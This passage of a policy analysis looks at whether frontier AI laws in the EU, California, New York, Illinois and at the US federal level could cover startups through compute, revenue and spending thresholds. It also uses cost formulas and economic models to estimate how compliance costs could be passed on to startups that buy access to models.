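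## Whether the thresholds will come to cover smaller companies

Cursor crossed the EU's thresholds by training on a scale that few startups attempt. Others may cross one more easily as computing gets cheaper, or if legislators lower the thresholds. Sacks has warned that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

### Models and companies above the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing, has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Its list leaves out models released after mid-2025. The 33 models came from only 12 companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The other nine companies are xAI, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, the oil company Aramco, and three startups: Zhipu in China, Mistral in France and Inflection in the United States.

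Models from small companies had already reached the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Inflection reported using that much to train Inflection-2, and Epoch estimated that Mistral Large 2 used about twice as much. The American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP was still far above what most developers used. Epoch estimated that only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had exceeded it.

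These counts are approximate. Epoch couldn't rule out another 22 models. When a developer hasn't published enough detail, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, but the true figure is a third of that and below the threshold. A regulator trying to check a developer's figure from outside would have the same problem.

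Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many "notable" models will pass 10^26 FLOP. A model is notable if it is state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive or historically important.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

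*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The median scenario extends past trends, including 4.6-fold annual growth in the compute used for the largest training run. In the conservative scenario, spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at about $30 billion, and only one or two developers sustain that spending. The aggressive scenario includes a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030.

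The number of companies will grow more slowly than the number of models. If developers average as many models each as they do on Epoch's current list, 30 models would mean about 11 companies, and 235 would mean about 85. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because a single laboratory that releases three large models a year adds twelve models to the count in four years.

However, Epoch's projections are especially likely to miss small companies' models. When it published them, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable enough for Epoch to count. As 10^26 FLOP becomes ordinary, more of the models above it will not be considered notable. Epoch also counts only new training runs, so it would leave out many modified models that the EU's one-third rule covers.

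The counts rise so fast because the threshold is fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest one. A law that set its threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would therefore keep covering a small group of models. But a startup could apply that test only if the leading developer disclosed how much compute it had used.

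### What it costs to reach a threshold

A company can estimate the cost of a training run from the speed and rent of its chips:

cost = training compute ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour if it achieves 40% of that speed in practice (its utilisation). At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at $2 each. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million and needs around 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days.

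Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides a rough check on this formula. Epoch estimates from the model's benchmark scores that training it took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $50 million by the formula. Dario Amodei has said it cost "a few $10M's" to train.

The assumed speed is close to that of Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. If it rents for $3 an hour instead of $2, training runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP cost $21 million and $208 million. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.25 times as fast, so at an assumed $4 an hour it would lower the costs to $12 million and $123 million. Costs depend heavily on the rental contract, but at any of these prices a well-funded startup could afford 10^25 FLOP, and only a few could afford 10^26.

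The table shows what happens over five years if the cost of each operation falls by 20% or 30% a year, starting from the $2 chip. The 30% rate is near the upper end of what Epoch's figures suggest. Compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.6 times a year, and spending on their hardware about 3 times. Cheaper computing and longer training runs together account for the remaining factor of roughly 1.5. If cheaper computing explained all of it, the cost of each operation would be falling by about 35% a year.

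| Threshold | Cost now | After five years at 20% a year | After five years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (EU, basic duties) | $139,000 | $46,000 | $23,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU, systemic risk) | $14 million | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (American states) | $139 million | $46 million | $23 million |

At the faster rate, it would take about six and a half years for the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run to fall to what a 10^25 FLOP run costs today. At the slower rate, it would take about ten years.

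Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, a post published by a16z, estimate that as much as 90% of a model's total cost comes before the final training run, in research, data work and failed attempts. If so, a company that reaches 10^26 FLOP might spend $1.4 billion in total today. If all these costs fell by 30% a year, it might spend $230 million in five years. Salaries probably won't fall, so the total would be higher.

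Appenzeller and Perault also warn that work that needs a huge data center today may one day run on a laptop. Laptops are still far from reaching these thresholds, since one that performed 10^13 useful operations a second would need about 300,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

Cheaper computing will still bring some startups above 10^26 FLOP, but in California, New York and Illinois they would have only the lighter duties until their revenue passed $500 million. The EU has no revenue test, so a startup that spends $14 million on a training run can already face the heavier duties. The EU's basic duties can apply to a run that costs less than one engineer's salary. Midha's fear that fixed thresholds will cover more companies over time is therefore much more justified in the EU than in the United States.

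### How legislators have moved the thresholds

California's legislators changed SB 53's thresholds twice in the summer of 2025. As of July 8, the bill covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever the company's revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September 5, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, a change the committee lists among concessions to the bill's opponents.

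The September version raised the threshold for the heavier duties, but it also added a tier of lighter duties that covers some small companies. A company above the compute threshold with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties as a developer under the July proposal, but it falls in the lighter tier under the September version.

New York's amendments had a similar effect. At the chip prices above, nearly any company that reached 10^26 FLOP would have met the original RAISE Act's test of $100 million in spending on computing. But if costs fell by 30% a year, a single run at 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million after one year, and the original test would have begun to exempt new developers. The amended law applies the lighter duties to those developers however little they spend. However, a company that has spent $150 million on computing but earns $90 million a year no longer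 has the heavier duties.

Illinois kept the same thresholds as California. So none of the three states has lowered the 10^26 threshold, and their changes to the revenue and spending tests mostly favour small companies.

The federal proposals vary more. The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, kept the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and would exempt companies with $50 million or less in gross revenue from even the lighter duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It would also block states from regulating AI model development for three years. During that time, a startup above the compute threshold could be free of both state and federal duties until its gross revenue exceeded $50 million.

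In July they introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with different tests. Under the bill, a "large" developer has more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill counts spending on AI development and measures both amounts over the previous 36 months, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation. Large developers would need independent audits every year. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

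A billion dollars over three years is about $333 million a year, and several young laboratories could plausibly spend that much long before they earned $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would impose heavier duties on them sooner than state law does. It would be less likely to impose those duties on big companies that do little AI development. Airbnb, for example, might count as a large developer under state law, but it would count as one under the FRONTIER Act only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development in three years.

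| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Company test for heavier duties | Change for smaller companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | Starting point | California Assembly Committee |
| SB 53, proposed amendments, July 2025 | Unchanged | Revenue over $100 million | Moved up; smaller companies exempt | California Assembly Committee |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Unchanged | Revenue over $500 million | Moved up for heavier duties, down for lighter ones | California Assembly Committee |
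| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Unchanged | Revenue over $500 million, replacing $100 million in computing costs | Mostly moved up for heavier duties, down for lighter ones | Center for Data Innovation |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Unchanged | Revenue over $500 million | None | Center for Data Innovation |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Unchanged | Close to the states' | Moved up; no duties at or below $50 million in revenue | Future of Privacy Forum |
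| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Unchanged | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending over 36 months | Moved down for laboratories that spend heavily | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan; PolicyRisk |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Moved down on compute; no duties below the company test | Anthropic |

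### Whether Anthropic's draft would cover small companies

Anthropic's framework is the only proposal in the table that lowers the compute threshold. The dispute with Sacks is about the draft bill that followed in October, and depends on whether that bill kept the framework's revenue and spending tests.

Anthropic's draft bill probably did exclude startups and very small companies. Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted. Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* also said that rules should not apply to these companies, and suggested using revenue or research spending to exclude them. Anthropic would probably have said so if it had dropped the idea from its bill.

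This evidence is still indirect. Cimino added that the draft doesn't include everything Anthropic would like in law. Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc mentions a test of company size when describing the draft. Their accounts focus on how the government could block a model, who could evaluate one and which state laws the bill would override.

Without the company tests, a $14 million training run would be enough to bring a startup under the law, and in five years the same run might cost $2.3 million. Sacks's prediction would then be reasonable, at least for startups that train their own models. With the tests, the rules would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

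That list may already be missing Cursor. Based on the earlier figures for its revenue and Composer 2.5's training compute, the startup would meet both of Anthropic's conditions, including the lower compute threshold, though it falls short of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

### Young laboratories

Young laboratories are a difficult case for the other tests too. Suppose one has earned $80 million and spent $400 million on AI in each of the past three years, and has just trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The proposals would treat it very differently:

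- The three states would give it the lighter duties, because its revenue is below $500 million.
- The Great American AI Act draft would do the same.
- The FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer, because its spending over 36 months comes to $1.2 billion.
- Anthropic's test would exempt it, because it neither earns $500 million nor spends $1 billion in a year.
- The EU would presume that its model carries systemic risk.

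The American proposal with the lowest compute threshold is the only one that would leave this laboratory alone.

Anthropic's framework requires high revenue or high spending, while the FRONTIER Act requires both for its large tier. A laboratory with no product and $3 billion of investors' money to spend each year would meet Anthropic's test but fall outside the Act's large tier, whatever it built.

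Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting" a threshold that included $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED replied that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital, so a handful of promising startups could arguably meet it. They may both be right, since they seem to mean different things by "startup". Companies that raise billions may still be short of people who can run a safety evaluation, and assigning researchers to one takes them away from improving the model.

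### Which companies each test gets wrong

The case against measuring training costs is strongest when several companies contribute to one model. Appenzeller and Perault ask how much a developer has spent if it puts $10 million into fine-tuning a model that cost another company $40 million to train. Counting only the $10 million would let companies build on an expensive model while reporting a small cost, but counting all $50 million would attribute to a startup $40 million that it didn't spend.

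Their most extreme example is a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on about a million examples of step-by-step reasoning. They estimate that the fine-tuning cost less than $1,000. By the formula above, that is right only if the examples averaged fewer than about 1,700 tokens, and reasoning examples are often longer. But even $10,000 would be trivial compared with the roughly $1 billion they estimate for all of Meta's and DeepSeek's research behind the model. A cost test could include only the fine-tuning, all of that research, or something in between.

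Appenzeller and Perault prefer a threshold based on revenue. A company with high revenue can hire lawyers and accountants, and it has usually succeeded in selling a product, so the test leaves new companies free to develop models. They accept that a low threshold would fail, such as the one in a Colorado proposal that would have exempted some developers only if they earned less than $5 million. They mention as alternatives a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold and a congressional bill on large online platforms with a $550 billion cutoff. Those numbers would exempt many companies that are not startups, since even the Texas threshold would have exempted Anthropic, which has revenue of $65 billion a year.

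A revenue test also counts revenue that has nothing to do with AI. Aramco is on Epoch's list because of one model trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it trained a model with ten times as much compute, its oil sales would make it a large developer under a state law that applied to it. Anthropic's framework avoids this by counting only AI-related revenue, but then companies must decide how much of a product's revenue comes from its AI features. A revenue test can also give companies a reason to stay just below the threshold.

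A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that rules should depend on the company more than on its models, and suggests applying them based on annual spending on AI research or computing. A company would then know whether the rules covered it before it trained its next model. A spending test would also cover a laboratory that spends billions but has no revenue, which a revenue test would miss. But it would miss a company that got good results with little spending, for example by distillation.

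The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace fixed numbers with a definition based on dangerous capabilities. It argues that the 10^26 threshold never had a strong technical basis. The Biden administration chose the figure for an executive order in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Developers can train more efficiently, and they can also get a capable model without a large training run by pruning an existing one (removing parts that contribute little) or quantizing it (storing its parameters less precisely). Under its proposal, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write the new definition with companies' help and update it regularly.

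A capability test would follow the risk more closely than the others, but it could be the hardest for startups to deal with. Before training a model, they could only guess whether the law would cover it. Afterwards they would have to test it for dangerous capabilities, perhaps at considerable expense, to find out that they were exempt. The category also might not stay as small as the Center for Data Innovation hopes. If the definition covers any model that can help someone build a biological weapon, more companies will be able to train such a model each year as methods improve. A definition based on the most advanced models of the day would stop covering older capabilities as newer models surpassed them, even if those capabilities were still dangerous.

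| Test | Whom it can wrongly cover | Whom it can miss | Can a startup tell before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A startup whose model is far behind the frontier, once computing is cheap | Developers of distilled or very efficient models | Usually, if it trains from scratch |
| Training cost | A startup that builds on a costly model, if earlier costs count | A company that cheaply modifies a costly model, if they don't | Only roughly |
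| Revenue | A large company with little AI business | A rich laboratory with few sales | Yes, if the test uses last year's figure |
| Research spending | A young laboratory with little revenue | A company that gets strong results cheaply | Mostly, once the law defines research |
| Capability | A startup whose small model turns out unexpectedly strong | A developer whose tests fail to reveal a model's abilities | No |

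Startups get the best protection when the heavier duties apply only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a company-size threshold, as in most of the American proposals. But those duties then don't apply to a small company with a dangerous model, which is why Williams and colleagues reject revenue as a guide to risk.

### Who can change the thresholds

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the thresholds through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. More efficient hardware could justify raising the compute threshold so that it keeps covering only the most advanced models, while better algorithms could justify lowering it, because a model trained with less compute can be just as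 dangerous.

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, although by February 2025 Grok-3 had been trained with 46 times that much compute. Appenzeller and Perault doubt that any regulator can keep up with the technology. Until the Commission updates the threshold, a startup whose model exceeds it has to rebut the presumption that the model poses systemic risk, though that should become easier as the frontier advances.

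California considered giving its attorney general similar power. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The definition would have had to cover "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. If the attorney general found that poorer or less advanced companies also posed a serious risk, he or she would have had to report this to the legislature and could not have added those companies without a new law.

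In September, lawmakers removed officials' power to change the thresholds, leaving only the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. Opponents of the bill had wanted this change because it prevents officials from extending the law to more companies. But it also prevents them from raising the compute threshold when 10^26 FLOP becomes cheap, so a startup that wants relief will need a majority in both houses of the legislature.

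The Great American AI Act draft would follow California's approach, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation making yearly recommendations starting by January 1, 2028. It would also let the Commerce Department define by regulation when a modification to a model is "substantial". This definition could matter more than the compute threshold to a startup that updates its model every few weeks, because each substantial modification it releases would require a new transparency report.

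## How compliance costs could reach startups

Engine expects developers to pass on to startups some of the cost of complying with frontier AI laws. Whether they do depends on the kind of cost, and published estimates suggest that a startup that only buys access to a model would pay little extra.

### Fixed costs and per-use costs

A fixed cost, such as writing a safety framework, is roughly the same for a model with a thousand users as for one with a million. A per-use cost grows with the number of requests. For example, a developer that runs a second, smaller model to screen every request for signs of a weapons project pays for extra computing each time a customer uses the API.

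SB 53 mostly creates fixed costs, because none of the duties listed in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* costs more when customers send more requests. Screening requests does add a cost for each one. The law doesn't require screening, but a large developer that promises it in its framework can face a penalty for dropping it.

A developer that already charges the most profitable price has no reason to raise it when a fixed cost goes up. Suppose that price is $4 per million tokens. A new $5 million audit lowers the developer's profit by $5 million at every price it might choose, so $4 is still the most profitable. This reasoning is weaker for a developer that has kept its prices low to win customers, because it could earn more now by raising them, and its investors may insist that it do so.

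### How much of a per-use cost suppliers pass on

A per-use cost does change the most profitable price, because each sale now earns less. The simplest way to calculate the effect is to assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Customers then buy a quantity Q at the price P = a − bQ, where a is the price at which nobody buys and b sets the slope of the line. Each unit costs the supplier c to serve, and the supplier also has fixed costs F. A monopolist's profit is (P − c) × Q − F, which is highest at this price:

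P = (a + c) ÷ 2

F doesn't appear in the formula, which is the earlier point about fixed costs in mathematical form. If c rises by $1, the price rises by 50 cents, so a monopolist passes on half of a per-use cost. If n equal competitors each decide how much to sell, the price is:

P = (a + n × c) ÷ (n + 1)

When n competitors all bear a cost, they pass on n/(n + 1) of it, which is two-thirds with two competitors and 80% with four. The share rises with more competitors because their margins are thinner, leaving less room to absorb the cost.

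A size threshold lowers the share of the compliance cost that customers pay. If a law covers only k of the n competing suppliers, the price rises by k/(n + 1) of the cost. When three of four suppliers are covered, customers pay 60% of the cost, compared with 80% if all four were covered, and the exempt supplier gains business from the other three.

These results depend on demand being a straight line. If a monopolist's customers instead always bought about 3% less when the price rose by 1%, its most profitable price would be one and a half times its cost per unit, so it would raise the price by $1.50 for every $1 of extra cost per unit. Nobody knows the shape of demand for AI models well enough to rule this out.

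Fixed costs can still raise prices by reducing the number of competitors. In a market where a is $10 and c is $2, three suppliers would charge $4. If a new fixed cost makes the third supplier unprofitable and it leaves, or never enters, the price rises to about $4.67. A new per-use cost of 10 cents would raise the three suppliers' price by only 7.5 cents, so losing a supplier would raise the price a startup pays for model access by about nine times as much.

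The states' revenue test reduces this danger by exempting new suppliers from the heavier duties. In the EU, a supplier can face fixed costs before it has sold anything.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends $50 million a year on compliance, or 0.5% of its revenue, and raises all its prices by 0.5% to recover the whole amount, although much of the cost is fixed. A startup that spends a fifth of its revenue on model access would then pay an extra 0.1% of its revenue, or $5,000 a year if its annual revenue is $5 million.

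A startup that spends 60% of its revenue on model access would pay an extra 0.3% of its revenue, or $15,000. The developer's compliance bill would have to reach $500 million a year to cost the first startup 1% of its revenue.

A smaller developer would find it harder to pass on a fixed cost. To recover $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would have to raise its prices by 4%, while a rival with $10 billion would need to raise them by only 0.2%. The smaller developer would probably have to accept a lower profit instead, so the cost would burden young developers more than their customers.

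### Published cost estimates

The $50 million in the example is probably too high for the paperwork that state laws require. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) estimated that a frontier developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply with the RAISE Act in the first year, and 280 to 1,600 hours each year after that. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. If the $10 billion developer passed on the higher figure in full, the startup with $5 million in revenue would pay about $56 more.

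Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no obvious reason to understate its cost. But he got the figures by asking several AI models to read the bill and estimate the hours compliance would take, and their answers varied widely. He had used the same method in AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, where he called compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". The version of the RAISE Act he studied required independent audits, which the final law does not. An estimate in hours may leave out an outside auditor's fees, a cost that will matter in Illinois.

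The most detailed estimate for the EU is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with a draft article of the AI Act that would have applied to every foundation model. It assumed each model would need five extra employees, on San Francisco salaries, for at least three months to carry out internal evaluations. It added the cost of an external evaluation, plus €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system.

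The table gives these estimates and one for the EU's rules on high-risk uses. The euro totals are sums of the separate costs that The Future Society lists.

| Rule | Estimated cost | Share of investment in the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 1,070–2,810 hours, then 280–1,600 hours a year | Not given | Rinehart |
| Draft EU article, model trained with 10^24 FLOP | About €824,000 | 1.34% | The Future Society |
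| Draft EU article, 10^25 FLOP | About €981,000 | 0.42% | The Future Society |
| Draft EU article, 10^26 FLOP | About €1.4 million | 0.07% | The Future Society |
| EU rules on a high-risk AI system | About $600,000, then $100,000 a year | Not given | *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* |

The EU figures support Midha's claim that compliance costs are largely fixed. Between the smallest and largest models, investment rises about 33-fold while compliance costs rise only 1.7-fold.

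The percentages probably understate the burden on a small developer. The Future Society assumed that every developer buys its own chips and spends €41 million a year on staff, based on OpenAI's payroll. A startup can rent chips instead. At the $2 an hour used earlier, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so €824,000 in compliance costs would add more than half to that. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, compliance would add only about 1%.

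The final AI Act requires less of small models' developers than the draft did. The developer of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has to provide documentation but doesn't have to run the evaluations. The Future Society estimated that technical documentation alone would cost €20,000 to €30,000, and the quality management system made up the rest of the €360,000 total. The final Act's basic duties for foundation models don't include a quality management system.

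No comparable figure exists for the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can meet the final rules. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that the code contains only an acknowledgement that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". The same article reports the table's estimate for high-risk systems, which comes from the German Federal Statistical Office. The company that makes the application bears that cost. A startup with $5 million in revenue that sold CV-sorting software would spend 12% of a year's revenue on initial compliance, which is 120 times the $5,000 in the worked example. Rules on uses can also affect model developers, because customers who face high compliance costs may not adopt AI at all (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

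A frontier law adds less to developers' costs than its duties cost in total, because developers already do some of the required work. Their existing model cards can satisfy California's transparency rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A second state law also doesn't double the cost, because a large developer can probably use one safety framework for both California and New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that the two states' laws have matching wording.

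Fixed costs may also fall as AI improves. *Automated Compliance* (2026) predicts that AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision, and concludes that AI progress "hedges the costs of AI regulation". This would help small developers most, but it would do less to reduce the cost of work that an outside party must do, such as an independent audit.

All these figures leave out the cost of delay. If a new model would bring its developer an extra $1 billion a year, releasing it a month late to finish an evaluation costs about $83 million in lost revenue, more than the entire compliance budget in the example. Startups waiting for the model would also lose time.

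### API prices

Prices for model access have fallen by far more than any plausible compliance cost would raise them. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 when it launched in March 2023, and $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic charged $75 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $25 for Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, two months after Newsom signed SB 53. A 0.5% increase in the price of Opus 4.5 would add 12.5 cents per million output tokens, compared with the $50 drop from Opus 4.1.

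These price cuts don't show that compliance is free. They all came before the law took effect, and prices might have fallen slightly further without it. A better test would compare price changes after January 2026 at developers the law covers with those at similar developers it doesn't. Even then, an effect of half a percent would be hard to detect when prices can fall by two-thirds in one release.

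A startup's model bill can also rise while the price per token falls, because reasoning models produce many more tokens to answer the same question and startups tend to use models more as they get cheaper. The law is therefore an unlikely cause of a startup's rising model costs.

### Safety standards for developers and startups

The formulas above treat a startup as an ordinary customer, although many startups also improve the model they buy. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study how a safety rule for one company changes what the other does. The paper has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their game has two players, a developer that makes a general model and a specialist, such as a startup, that adapts it:

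1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the startup or both.
2. The developer invests in the model's safety and performance, or stays out of the market.
3. The startup sees the result and adds its own investment, or stays out.
4. They sell the product and split the revenue.

Customers pay more for a product that is safer or performs better. Each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes, so doubling the improvement costs four times as much.

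The table uses the paper's simplest case, in which both companies have the same costs and each gets half of the revenue. The minimums of 0.4 and 0.3 are illustrative. Laufer and colleagues found that combined profit was highest with minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the finished product. The units are arbitrary.

| Minimum safety level | Safety the developer adds | Safety the startup adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Startup's profit |
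|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4, startup only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.3, developer only | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.373 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the startup | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A rule that applies only to the startup makes the product less safe, even though the two companies would have exceeded the required minimum of 0.4 without it. The developer knows that the startup must reach 0.4 to sell anything, so it stops investing in safety and leaves all of that work to the startup, which loses 39% of its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind reduces safety whenever costs take this form and both companies would have invested in safety and performance without a rule.

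In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each would like the other to invest more in safety but cannot trust it to keep a promise to do so, and the rule makes that promise binding.

For startups, this is an argument against Midha's proposal to regulate applications rather than models. Frontier laws are closer to the case in the third row, where the startup's profit rises by 7% because it sells a safer product without paying for the improvement.

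That gain depends on customers paying for the extra safety. A hospital might pay more for software that makes fewer mistakes in clinical notes. But frontier laws target dangers such as a model helping with nerve agents, and parents are unlikely to pay more for a tutoring app because its model refuses to do that. If customers paid nothing extra, the startup in the third row would not gain, and it would lose only if the developer left the market.

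The game also assumes that the startup can't make the model less safe, but Williams and colleagues stress that fine-tuning can do this. The players divide revenue in fixed shares, so the developer can't respond to a rule by raising its API price. The minimums depend on a company's role, not its size. The proofs cover only one developer and one startup, without competitors. Laufer himself writes in the Fast Company article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model "is not a measure of any existing law".

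### Competition policy and computing subsidies

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a game centered on API prices. A single provider sets one price for fine-tuning its model and another for using the fine-tuned version. (OpenAI's old Davinci model, for example, cost $6 per million tokens to fine-tune and $12 to use.) Two rival startups then choose how much data to fine-tune on, see the quality of each other's products and set their own prices. More data makes a better product, but the provider's computing costs and the startups' data preparation costs rise with the square of the amount of data.

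The startups pass on part of any rise in the price of using the model. If the quality of their products stays the same, Qian and colleagues' equations put that part at:

(1 + θ) ÷ (2 + θ)

Here θ measures how strongly customers respond to a difference between the two startups' prices. The startups pass on half the increase if customers ignore such differences, two-thirds if θ is 1, and nearly all if θ is very large. The startup in the worked example could therefore pass on at least half of its $5,000 if its rival's costs rose too.

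Cheaper computing always benefits the provider and consumers in this game, but it can hurt the startups. When the provider lowers the price of fine-tuning, both startups spend more on data to outdo each other, and the provider may charge more for using the model. If computing was expensive to begin with, these added costs outweigh the savings.

This result applies in reverse to a safety rule that makes fine-tuning more expensive for the provider, such as by requiring it to check customers' training data. If that cost rose with the amount of data in the same way computing costs do, the rule would reduce startups' profits where computing is cheap and could increase them where it is expensive. Consumers would be worse off in both cases.

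The paper is mainly about government policy towards the startups' market. Rules that make customers more responsive to differences in quality always raise the provider's profit and lower the startups'. Rules that strengthen price competition can raise the startups' profits, because the provider may respond by charging them less. Subsidies for computing help startups only where computing is already fairly cheap. Beijing pays up to 30% of some companies' computing costs, and Shenzhen pays up to 50%.

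Qian and colleagues include no safety rules, fixed compliance costs or size thresholds. They also assume that serving a request costs the provider nothing, so their game doesn't cover a provider that has to pay to screen each one. Both startups stay in the market throughout and have no other supplier, which leaves out new entrants and open-weight alternatives.

### Rules that reward openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies laws that exempt open-source models from some duties, as the EU's AI Act does. In its game, a regulator sets a threshold for openness on a scale from 0 to 1 and a penalty for any model below it. The penalty can represent the cost of the duties that open models avoid.

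After building a model, a developer negotiates with a startup over how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, and the startup decides how much to improve it. A more open model is cheaper for the startup to improve, but the startup pays more of the cost of running it. Openness also reduces the developer's revenue from selling access, though the developer gains some reputation and saves on hosting.

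If the division of revenue and the model's final quality stay the same, the developer will meet the threshold only under this condition:

penalty > threshold × (lost revenue + release costs − value of reputation − hosting savings)

The amounts in brackets are for opening the model completely. Suppose they are $50 million, $20 million, $10 million and $10 million. The net cost of full openness is $50 million, so with a threshold of 0.6 the penalty must exceed $30 million.

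If the penalty is too low, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. The startup loses too, because the developer negotiates a larger share of the revenue. A fixed cost can therefore reach a startup through negotiation, even though it wouldn't change the developer's best list price. This is more relevant to a big customer with its own contract than to a startup that pays the list price. A developer with thousands of customers must also pay its compliance costs whether or not it reaches a deal with any one of them, so it has less reason to demand that a particular customer share those costs.

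If the penalty is high enough, the developer opens the model and the startup can improve it more cheaply. Both companies can end up better off if the original model is weak, but if it is strong, the startup gains and the developer loses. If both the penalty and the threshold are too high, the developer withdraws the model and the startup earns nothing.

The AI Act can have this effect only on models without systemic risk, since models with systemic risk don't get its open-source exemptions. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out competition between developers and the safety risks of more capable models.

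Their threshold concerns openness, so the game has no equivalent of the states' $500 million revenue test. Each of the three papers models only one developer, so none could represent such a test without adding a second. If one developer were above the revenue threshold and another below it, a startup could switch to the exempt developer when the covered one raised its prices. How much this protected the startup would depend on whether the exempt developer's model was good enough for its product.

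## Whether frontier rules restrict startups' access to models

A startup can switch developers only if another one will sell it a good enough model. Twice in June 2026, the federal government kept most startups from using the newest models. Anthropic took two models offline for almost three weeks after an export-control order, and OpenAI limited a release to about 20 companies at the White House's request. Neither restriction came from a frontier law, but they are the best evidence so far of what startups lose when a model is unavailable.

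### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

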